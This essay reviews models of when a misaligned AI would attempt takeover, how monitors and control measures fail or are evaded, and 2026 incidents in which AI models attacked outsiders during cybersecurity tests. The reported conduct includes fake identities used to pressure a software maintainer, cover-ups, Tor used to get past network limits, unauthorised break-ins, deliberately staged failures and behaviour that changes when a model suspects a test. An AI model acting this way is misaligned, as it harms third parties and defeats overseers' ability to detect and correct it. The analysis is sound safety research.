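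Some AIs would have no reason to wait because they don't care about the distant future. *Scheming AIs* considers an AI that wants only the reward from its current training task. If a takeover is at least six months away and the task will be over sooner, the AI gains nothing by planning for one. It might report other AIs' plans to people if that earned it more reward.

Another commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* doubted that the weakest dangerous AIs would follow any such rule, and thought some would probably break out too early and others would wait too long. Somebody replied that a system with more than about a 5 percent chance of taking over would be fairly rational overall. The first commenter agreed about its understanding of the world, but thought it might still reason badly about its own future versions, because training may not have prepared it for that.

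If AIs differ in patience, people will catch the impatient ones first. Developers who keep correcting or withdrawing systems that misbehave would gradually be left with systems that are either safe or good at waiting. Early attempts by some AIs are therefore no evidence that the rest are safe rather than waiting.

### Alternatives to a takeover attempt

An AI also has options besides waiting and attacking. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably try other things before a risky takeover, such as trading, asking for legal rights, or arguing publicly for its values in the hope that its writings would outlast it.

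A commenter on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that a takeover can be easy and still not be worth it, because conflict is wasteful, other AIs might join the defence, and an AI that can lawfully earn most of what it wants gains little by taking the rest. Other commenters disagree. One thinks the peaceful option would be worth close to nothing to an AI whose values barely overlap with ours. Another points out that an AI could gain control through persuasion or legal lobbying, so a peaceful route might also end with the AI in control.

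Developers could try to make the peaceful option better. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) discusses deals with misaligned AIs that have no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. If such an AI cares only about expected results, it should accept any certain reward worth more than 1 percent of what that control would bring. If it thinks people have only a one in five chance of keeping their word, they have to offer more than 5 percent. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also treats people's inability to make credible promises as a key obstacle, but describes the problem as easier to solve than others have suggested. Stronger AIs would want much more. The AI in the waiting example, with its 38 percent chance, would turn down anything worth less than 38 percent of a successful takeover.

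*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) replies to Saklakov with another alternative, in which the AI cooperates with people while gradually building an industrial base in space. At first the AI needs Earth's factories and supply chains, so it would lose a great deal in a fight and gain more by cooperating. As it becomes less dependent on Earth, people become less able to shut it down, without any confrontation. Saklakov's p, C and r would therefore all change over time, and early cooperation could be the better choice even for a patient and ambitious AI.

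Potapov's argument is qualitative, and Potapov says that it doesn't solve alignment. The argument is more reassuring about the risk of war than about the loss of human control, because an AI that people can no longer shut down has more or less taken over, even if no one could ever have detected an attempt.

It also exposes a conflict between the two models. In the confrontation model, an AI in less danger of shutdown is less willing to attempt a takeover. Lowering p from 1 to 0.1 percent raises the chance of success it requires from 51 to 92 percent. In the waiting model, a lower removal rate makes takeover more likely because the AI has longer to prepare. The results differ because Saklakov's AI gets something it values from every step it works under human control, while the AI in the waiting model values only winning. Promising AIs a long and secure period of service would therefore make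 the first kind safer and the second kind more dangerous, and developers may not know which kind they have.

### The burglar's problem

In the models described so far, the AI gains nothing until it wins. An AI might instead gain power in small steps, for example by acquiring money, computing power or access without authorisation, and it could then lose what it had gained. Christensen and Irle (2017), in *An Elementary Method for the Explicit Solution of Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems*, discuss a classic version of this situation, in which a burglar adds to his loot with every burglary but loses all of it if he is arrested, and must decide when to stop.

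Let a be the average haul, q the chance of getting away with each burglary, and L the loot so far. One more burglary leaves the burglar with q(L + a) on average, so it is worth doing only if this is more than L. He should stop once

L ≥ aq/(1 − q).

Looking only one step ahead works here, though it is often a poor way to plan. The loot never shrinks while the burglar is free, so once another burglary isn't worth the risk, no later one will be either. He should stop when he has nine average hauls if the chance of arrest is 10 percent each time, or 99 if it is 1 percent.

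An AI in the burglar's position would become more cautious as it gained power. It would take the most risks early on, when it had little to lose and was probably easiest to stop. Better detection would make it stop sooner. For example, raising the chance of being caught from 1 to 10 percent reduces the stopping point from 99 gains to nine. By contrast, an AI following the waiting rule does nothing at first and takes its one big risk later.

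The comparison no longer holds if power makes the AI harder to catch. Suppose that by the time the AI has accumulated nine average gains, it has learned enough about the monitoring to cut its chance of being caught from 10 to 1 percent. The stopping point then moves from nine average gains to 99, so the AI continues. If its growing power keeps reducing the risk quickly enough, the AI never reaches the stopping point.

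An AI that stops can also still be removed, whereas a burglar who retires keeps what he has. This gives the AI an extra reason to continue if more power would protect it from removal. The AI also has a final prize to aim for, a takeover, and the burglar has no equivalent. If the AI values its resources at 50 and a takeover at 1,000, a 10 percent chance of success has an expected value of 100, so the AI should risk everything it has. It would hold back only if its resources were worth more than 100.

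Christensen and Irle also consider a gang whose members decide together when to stop. If the police seize all the loot whenever they catch anyone, the gang faces the same problem as a single burglar with larger hauls. But if the gang loses only the arrested member's share, the simple rule can fail. For example, under the simple rule, two burglars who each face a 10 percent chance of arrest per burglary should stop when they have 18 average hauls between them. If one holds 14 and the other four, and the police arrest the one with 14, the other is well below his own stopping point of nine and has a reason to start again. Copies of an AI that hold separate resources could react in the same way, so shutting down the most successful copy might leave the others with less to lose and make them more willing to act.

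## Simulations with many AI systems

An AI that waits for the best moment to attempt a takeover has to estimate when that moment will come, and its estimate will probably be wrong. A single AI may act too early or too late. If there are many AIs, the first to act has probably badly overrated its chances.

The blogger titotal (2024) tried out this idea with simple simulations in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player who charges at the enemy while his team is still planning. titotal presents the simulations as illustrations of a speculative argument, not as serious predictions.

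### The earliest of a thousand guesses

The simulated world contains a thousand hostile AIs, all secretly planning to take over. Each gathers resources until it believes it has reached a target, such as an 80 percent chance of victory, and then attacks. Reaching the target takes ten years, but each AI has to guess how long it will take. The guesses follow a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds of them fall between eight and twelve years.

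When titotal ran the simulation repeatedly, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, and it never came close to year ten. Most of the AIs had good estimates, but only the lowest estimate affected the date of the first attack.

A guess below four years is more than three standard deviations too low, and any one AI has only about a 0.135 percent chance of making it. The chance that at least one of a thousand AIs does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000, or about 74 percent. This is the naive formula for repeated attempts, applied to mistakes instead of successes. The table uses the same bell curve for other numbers of AIs. (Its figures, like the other worked examples here, are illustrative arithmetic unless a source is named.)

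| Number of AIs | Average first attack if guesses vary by 2 years | Average first attack if guesses vary by 1 year | Chance that the first attack is not premature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 50% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 9.2 years | 12.5% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 8.5 years | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5.0 years | 7.5 years | practically 0% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | 6.8 years | practically 0% |

In titotal's own run with ten AIs, the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years and was almost never on time. With three AIs, according to the post, there was a decent chance that the first attack was on time and an equal chance that it was at least four years early. In fact, the chance was about 12.5 percent for an on-time attack and 7 percent for one at least four years early.

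Developers release AIs over time, and the earlier ones are probably worse at planning, so a second version of the simulation spreads the releases over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years for the first release to one year for the last, and the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses about how long they need falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median first attacker moved 7.6 years too soon. The best AIs needed little preparation and estimated it accurately, but they were released too late to attack first.

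The first attacker can also be well prepared. This happened when titotal spread the releases over fifty years, with the necessary preparation falling from a hundred years to one and the standard deviation from ten years to a tenth of a year. The last AIs attack at about year 51, so an early AI that needs a century would have to underestimate that time by almost fifty years to attack before them. When the first AIs needed seventy years instead of a hundred, the first attack was premature again. Overconfident AIs therefore attack first unless capabilities improve quickly and the early errors are small compared with the time the early AIs need.

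### Shared mistakes and shared overconfidence

The simulation treats the thousand guesses as independent. Copies of one model would probably make much the same guess, so a million copies might count as only one AI or a few. Different models also share errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third by chance. Their study and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

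Moderate correlation between the AIs' guesses delays the first attack, but not by enough to help them much. If an error shared by all thousand AIs accounts for half of the variance in their guesses, the first attack comes at 5.4 years on average instead of 3.5, which is still far too early. If the shared error accounts for 90 percent of the variance, the average is about eight years, and the first attack is premature roughly six times in seven.

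The simulation also assumes that the guesses are right on average. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on coding tasks before trying them, and every model they tested was overconfident. In a second experiment, they offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model had even odds of completing each contract, and would earn a dollar if it succeeded and lose a dollar if it failed. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and earned much more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that models overestimated their success rates on computer tasks by 13 to 41 percentage points, with GLM-5.2 at the low end and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B at the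 high end.

Hostile AIs with the same bias would attack even earlier than in the simulation, and a single AI would also tend to act too soon. But planning a takeover is very different from a short coding job, and some models became choosier after failing, so some AIs might learn caution from small setbacks before risking a large one.

### From a premature attack to a defeated one

The simulation shows only that the first attack comes early. titotal infers that it will probably fail, that people will notice, and that they will then respond strongly enough to stop the better-prepared AIs. These inferences don't follow directly from the simulation, which includes neither s nor d.

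Whether the attack fails depends on how an AI's chance of winning grows over the ten years. If it grows in proportion to the time spent preparing, an AI that attacks after 3.8 years has a 30 percent chance of winning, so the warning shot is very dangerous. If it grows with the cube of that time, the chance is about 4 percent. The argument holds only if growth is something like the cubic case, where the AI gains most of its strength late.

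People then have to recognise what has happened. In a fictional story titotal uses to illustrate the argument, they at first dismiss escaped AIs as malware. They become alarmed when an AI building a car factory kills several people to hide a secret laboratory, but relax again after a few quiet years. Governments ban AI development only after another AI releases a virus that kills thousands, so shutdown comes only after many AIs have been caught. With the cubic curve and no response, about six of the thousand AIs attack before year five, and the chance that at least one of them wins is roughly one in three.

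titotal makes a reasonable case that people would respond sooner than that, citing the security measures that followed the September 11 attacks and, like Carlsmith, nuclear power. A laughably bad first attack might make people complacent, but titotal thinks this would be a problem only if there were few hostile AIs, because a series of ever stronger attacks would be hard to ignore.

The first attack could also set off others, since the remaining AIs would expect a crackdown and might decide to act while they could. In the story, several dozen act at once, which would leave people no time to use the warning from the first attack.

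titotal concedes that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself so quickly that it goes from harmless to unstoppable with nothing in between. The post calls such a jump extremely unlikely. It adds that even if one is possible above a certain level of ability, AIs below that level could attack first and get the whole enterprise shut down.

Another objection is that the AIs could agree to wait for one another. titotal expects thousands of AIs with very different training to be too chaotic for that. Even if 90 percent of them were perfectly rational, they couldn't rely on the rest, and a group that formed to restrain the reckless ones might be discovered or betrayed. This reply is weaker for copies of a single model, which share the same training and may want the same things.

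An AI could also allow for its own errors by waiting until it was, say, 99.999 percent sure of winning. Waiting can be rational, but a few AIs that don't wait are enough to cause an early attack in the simulation. If 990 of the thousand added ten years to their estimates as a safety margin, the other ten would still bring the first attack forward to 6.9 years on average. titotal sees no reason to expect every AI to be so careful, especially since a flawed AI has little to lose if it expects its developer to replace it soon.

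### Losing control without an attempt

The AIs in that simulation take actions that people could notice and assign a date to, but EleutherAI's 2026 model contains no takeover attempts. It describes the cooperative and uncooperative AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI, to examine which kind will come to dominate.

Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it and it tends to reproduce itself in later systems. For example, an AI might do poor research on oversight, or shape its successor's training so that the successor shares its aims. The model counts tasks rather than AIs, so a single AI can be cooperative in some of its work and uncooperative in the rest. The model starts with 95 percent of the work cooperative.

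Uncooperative labour grows partly through what EleutherAI calls leakage, in which people and cooperative AIs produce it by accident. In the central estimate, about 6 percent of their effort leaks. No effort leaks in the other direction, because carelessness rarely makes an AI more cooperative. Uncooperative labour also grows by reproducing itself, and the central estimate assumes it does so as well as cooperative labour does.

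"Detect-and-fix coverage" is the accumulated stock of monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data that counters known kinds of misbehaviour. In the central estimate, developers observe half of all uncooperative behaviour and have fixed a little over half of what they observe, so their fixes intercept about 28 percent of the total. Humans and cooperative AIs add to this coverage, but it shrinks as systems become more complex and harder to monitor, and as uncooperative AIs work on ways to evade it.

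A simplified version of the equations shows where this leads. Let u be the uncooperative share of labour, k the leakage rate and f the share of uncooperative work that fixes intercept. Once AIs do nearly all the work, u settles where

u = (1 − f) × [k(1 − u) + u].

The bracket adds what leaks from cooperative labour to what uncooperative labour reproduces, and 1 − f is the part that the fixes miss. With k at 6.2 percent and f constant at 28 percent, u would settle at about 14 percent. But as u grows, there is more evasion and less cooperative labour to build monitors, so f falls to about 19 percent and u rises to about 21 percent. In the full model, which also allows for filters that destroy work instead of turning it into cooperative work, u settles at about 25 percent.

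That 25 percent is a share of labour, not a probability of takeover. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats any share above 10 percent as high risk. The model is also less reliable above that threshold because it leaves out open conflict between the two sides and any decision to move resources from building AI to making it safe.

Detection has much less effect here than in the basic model, where a single detection ends the series of attempts. In EleutherAI's model, a detection leads, after a delay, to a fix for one kind of behaviour, while the rest of the uncooperative labour continues.

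Control also does not change hands at any particular moment. On the central path, the uncooperative share of labour passes 10 percent roughly 1.4 years after AI labour first matches human labour in AI development, and it takes more than five years to pass 20 percent. It rises faster on many of the less favourable paths. The dates depend on how quickly AI labour grows, but the final share doesn't, because the model measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than in calendar years.

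### How little it takes to change the outcome

If uncooperative labour reproduces itself just 3 or 4 percent better than cooperative labour, the central path ends in full takeover instead of levelling off at 25 percent. Monitoring then keeps declining, because each increase in u lowers f, which raises u again. Keeping u below 10 percent would take a much larger change in the other direction, with uncooperative labour reproducing about 30 percent less well than cooperative labour.

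EleutherAI finds that halving the leakage from AI labour, monitoring about three times as much, or fixing known problems about six times as fast would also keep u below 10 percent. Even extremely fast fixing can't bring u much below 8 percent, since developers can fix only what they have observed. Starting with less uncooperative labour makes no difference in the long run.

The central result therefore depends heavily on self-propagation, for which there is hardly any evidence. EleutherAI uses current rates of all observed misbehaviour as if all of it reproduced itself. It acknowledges that this isn't true today, but argues that misbehaviour will probably become better at spreading. If only a tenth of it ever reproduces itself, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5 percent. A constant rate could also understate the danger. If the strength of self-propagation varies within the uncooperative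 pool, the strains that spread best will take over.

To account for this uncertainty, EleutherAI sampled many combinations of inputs. About 35 percent of the simulated worlds stayed below the 10 percent threshold. When leakage and self-propagation fluctuated over time, that share fell to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on the size and type of the fluctuations.

Developers can't easily tell which kind of world they are in, because they see only u multiplied by the share of misbehaviour they catch. An observed rate of 2.5 percent could mean that u is 5 percent and they catch half of the misbehaviour, or that u is 25 percent and they catch a tenth. For every sampled path that ends well, another ends badly even though its observed misbehaviour rate always stays within two percentage points of the first path's.

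The observed rate is still somewhat informative. The chance of a good outcome rises from 35 to 60 percent if the rate is no higher than today's when AI labour matches human labour, and drops to 29 percent if it is higher. These figures imply that the rate is no higher than today's in only about a fifth of the sampled worlds, and two in five of those still end badly. A sudden jump in leakage would be easier to notice than a slow rise, because newly uncooperative AIs need time to develop ways of hiding.

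In response to the objection that deceptive AIs would break any model of this sort, EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* argues that a deceiver can distort the observed rate of misbehaviour much more easily than the underlying rates of leakage and propagation. This helps only if somebody can measure those rates. EleutherAI proposes preserving old models and auditing them again with newer tools. If each new audit finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier audits missed a lot. Once new audits stop finding more, they have probably found most of it. So far, Anthropic's published audits tend to find more.

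### When misaligned variants spread

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) derives a condition under which misaligned AI reproduces faster than aligned AI. In its model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share x of its resources to humans, while a misaligned variant leaves nothing but risks being detected by monitors, with probability q, and losing a fraction σ of its resources.

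The aligned variant keeps 1 − x, and the misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread if and only if

σq < x.

For example, suppose aligned variants leave 20 percent of resources to humans, and monitors remove half the resources of each misaligned variant they detect. If the monitors detect 50 percent of misaligned variants, the expected penalty is 25 percent and those variants die out. If they detect 30 percent, the expected penalty is 15 percent and the misaligned variants take over, no matter how few there were at first. If aligned variants leave more to humans, the expected penalty must be larger to prevent this.

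The outcome also depends on the starting point if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors report nothing, so that detection falls from its initial value q₀ in proportion to the misaligned share. This creates a tipping point at a misaligned share of

1 − x/(σq₀).

In the example with 50 percent detection, the tipping point is 1 − 20/25, or 20 percent. Misaligned variants die out below that point, but above it they disable enough of the monitoring to take over. As in EleutherAI's model, monitoring weakens when there is more to catch. If monitors removed all of a detected variant's resources instead of half, the tipping point would rise to 60 percent.

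Mohseni concludes that developers should choose monitors from outside the population being monitored. Using a different company's AI may not be enough. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families barely reduced shared mistakes, and that in the worst cases up to 37 percent of the claims both models accepted were false. But honest mistakes differ from collusion, and a monitor from another family might still be less likely to cover for a misaligned AI.

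Mohseni simulates five AI variants with different degrees of alignment as AI becomes a thousand times more capable and less dependent on humans. The two most aligned variants start as 80 percent of the population. If the mix of variants stays fixed, humans are better off than before AI until capability has risen about 180-fold. With the fastest selection, they are better off only until it has risen about sevenfold. These results depend largely on the assumption that the chance of detection falls from about 65 percent to below 1 percent as capability grows. If the quality of monitoring holds steady, humans stay better off for longer.

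The condition σq < x also assumes that variants spread by keeping resources. At present developers decide which models to copy, and Mohseni counts a decision to retire a model as a penalty, so a developer that reliably withdrew misaligned models would impose a very heavy penalty. But developers choose largely by test results, which can favour AIs that merely look good. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated models whose "beliefs" each had a test score and a true value, and let the models with better scores contribute more to the next generation. When a cluster of deceptive beliefs, which score well but do harm, made up 10 percent of the initial pool, about 32 percent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, though the second figure also counts harmful, high-scoring beliefs from outside that cluster. Selecting more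 strongly on the test scores barely changed how much good the models did. Deception fell significantly only when the evaluators kept improving, the tests adapted to the models, and new beliefs kept entering the population.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how selection could instead favour alignment. AIs that share weights and infrastructure can fail together, and people may then choose to restore the ones that have helped them. Suppose helpful AIs grow by 5 percent a year and selfish ones by 10 percent, but a failure hits both once a decade. If people restore 90 percent of the helpful AIs and half of the selfish ones, the helpful AIs grow by about 47 percent over the decade and the selfish ones by 30 percent. If the selfish AIs learn to restore 80 percent of themselves, they more than double over the decade and the helpful AIs lose their advantage.

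This works only if AIs continue to need people's help and people can tell which AIs deserve it. Lo and Zhao find that both conditions can weaken. AIs may invest in repairing themselves, and people may stop checking because whoever checks bears the burden of a task that benefits everyone. Some alignment may also survive, but not enough to keep humans from declining.

Lo and Zhao also find that when evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties can favour AIs that hide their behaviour over AIs that change it. In Mohseni's condition, raising σ would then lower q, so a harsher penalty could help misaligned variants spread.

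## What incidents with AI systems show about detection and response

In the incidents that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026, AI systems overstepped the limits of tasks that people had given them but gained no lasting power. None of the incidents was a takeover attempt, so they don't help estimate s, the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. They do give some idea of how long people take to notice misconduct and what they do about it, for which most of the probabilistic models use invented numbers.

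### The July 2026 test

AISI is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise with tasks such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times. It left the models' internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most that the models could do.

In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, two of them from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created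 several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The attack continued after the maintainer caught it. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer could reject the code but had no power to switch Mythos 5 off, and AISI, which had that power, didn't yet know about the attack. The basic model treats a single detection as leading to shutdown, which assumes that whoever detects the attempt controls the AI or can quickly reach someone who does.

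AISI discovered the attack on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Mythos 5 had used Tor to get around some network restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. A side effect of the attack had triggered the alert, so a model that hadn't needed Tor might have carried on for longer. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

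Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The misconduct had begun up to three days earlier, so nearly all of the delay came before detection. The formula for a late shutdown includes only the attempts made after detection, and there would have been few of those here.

The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. A failed run could make the next one easier. If AISI had stopped only the first run, the accounts would still have been available to the others.

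### Failures that came to light later

Anthropic's incidents took much longer to surface. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. According to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the three hacked companies hadn't noticed.

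Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it had left out a set that also involved internet access. It came across that set in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no other cases as severe.

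In a less serious case that also took months to come to light, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic took more than two months to discover this, according to reports relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The tip had been marked as spam and apparently wasted little police time. It looked like ordinary spam, and nobody knew that an AI had sent it until Anthropic found it.

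The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

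In the basic model, a failed attempt is either caught at once or never. The January break-in and the police tip were detected only months later. An estimate of d from the final record would count them as catches, but late detection can't stop what the AI does in the meantime. Suppose people notice 9 percent of attempts at once and another 21 percent six months later. The estimate of d from the final record would be 30 percent. Against an AI that makes ten attempts a day, however, the useful value is close to 9 percent, because with an s of 1 percent most series of attempts would end within days.

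More cases may turn up. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned about 40,000 of its older evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### What people did after a catch

The responses mostly restricted what the models could reach. Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, according to Forkast. It later introduced more thorough monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. After the October review it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI disabled internal access to the most capable models during the emergency, and it is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

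These measures did not include a permanent shutdown. After AISI's disclosure, iTnews reported that Mythos 5 was available through an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. AISI and Anthropic both kept running it in simulations to study what had happened, and Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1.

Restricting the AI models may well have been reasonable. They had misbehaved with their usual filters off and with an internet connection that, in Anthropic's break-ins, they weren't supposed to have. Cutting the connection closes that route to every model, while withdrawing one model leaves it open to the next. In terms of the repeated-attempt models, people chose to lower s, raise d and let the series continue.

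The incidents are a poor test of what developers would do if they caught an AI secretly working against them. In its own cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. AISI's case is more worrying because Mythos 5 tried to make its activity look harmless, but it too was apparently trying to finish the exercise. Redwood Research's minimum policy, under which a company halts almost all use of a model it finds to be scheming, is still untried.

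### Whether a clear warning would bring a halt

Carlsmith hopes that early catches will serve as warning shots, and the summer's incidents had some of that effect. OpenAI called its July incident, in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a "warning shot". US Representative Ted Lieu said on 6 August that AISI's findings made it more urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which he had sponsored with a Republican colleague.

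People who doubt that a warning would halt AI development often point to COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions, yet it didn't lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They argue that if governments couldn't agree to stop a small field of research after a disaster of that size, they are unlikely to stop a far more profitable industry after a smaller one. But the pandemic was never a clear warning about research, because people still disagree about whether research had anything to do with it. The nuclear accidents that Carlsmith cites had an obvious cause, and they did change policy.

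A warning can also come before anything has gone wrong in the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on tests of OpenAI's model before its public release. In the simulations, the model attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. AISI had switched off filters designed to block such attacks, and OpenAI released the model despite the results.

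Early warnings may also look harmless. A weak AI's failed attempt to gain power could easily resemble a bug, a badly written instruction or a faulty network setting, and most strange behaviour by AI systems does have a cause of that kind. Anthropic first described its July cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic revised that view in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let them continue, and it regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

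Correcting the first account took about six weeks, even though the developer had full transcripts and wanted to know the answer. Developers who require near certainty before they shut an AI down could take longer. It may take a failure that does serious damage to persuade everybody, and by then s may no longer be small.

An AI might also make a few clumsy attempts and get caught on purpose, so that people trust their monitors too much or spend their time fixing the wrong weakness. None of the incidents shows any sign of this, but staged failures would make estimates of W too low. Suppose developers record 99 catches and one success, and so estimate W at 1 percent. If the AI staged 90 of the catches, only nine catches and one success were real attempts, and W is about 10 percent.

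Staging a failure makes sense for an AI only if its aims could still be achieved after it was caught. Under the "one and done" policy, a staged failure would lead to the same shutdown as a real one. The AI loses much less if developers respond by adding a restriction and carrying on, or if other copies with the same aims stay in service. A strict response policy therefore makes it harder for an AI to mislead people this way, but it might also make developers less keen to look for misconduct or to publish it.

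### Replaying the incident

Testers can rerun an incident with changes. On 23 October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account of AISI's experiments, which restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. A simulator without internet access generated the results of the model's actions, so no one could come to harm.

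On long tasks, models replace their earlier history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. For each number of additions they tried, they let the model continue 25 times, for up to 50 steps each time. It went on with the attack every time, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

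When asked, Mythos 5 with about four edits correctly answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that attacking would cause real harm. Asking an AI what it would consider wrong is therefore an unreliable way to predict what it will do partway through a long task.

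Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments for thinking that the maintainer was fake. When asked directly, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project in 90 percent of its answers, although many real developers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that would allow the attack to go ahead.

This kind of reasoning can mislead monitors too. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its three main incidents. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the uploaded package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions, catch such behaviour reliably. A monitor that relies on the AI's account of its situation may repeat the AI's mistakes,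 and d would then be lowest when the AI has reasoned its way to a false conclusion.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
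| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it considered an attack out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no practical way to attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might do so. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because it ran out of memory before the end in about three quarters of its runs.

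### When models suspect a test

These rates depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30 percent. AISI's figures for the two newer models were 1 and 0.3 percent. The tests used different scenarios and counted slightly different things, but someone who saw only Anthropic's results would think the newer models were much less safe than someone who saw only AISI's.

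A test may overstate the danger if the model suspects that its surroundings are fake, because it may then do things that it wouldn't do to real people. The test may also understate the danger, because a model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent is hard to interpret.

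Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, considered it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing about whether the drop in attacks came from better training or from this greater awareness of being tested. Both could have contributed. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which is some evidence for training, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

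Awareness of being tested could by itself produce a drop of this size. Suppose a model attacks 20 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it never suspects a test, and an otherwise identical successor does so in 95 percent of tests, the measured attack rate falls from 20 to 1 percent while the rate in real use stays at 20 percent.

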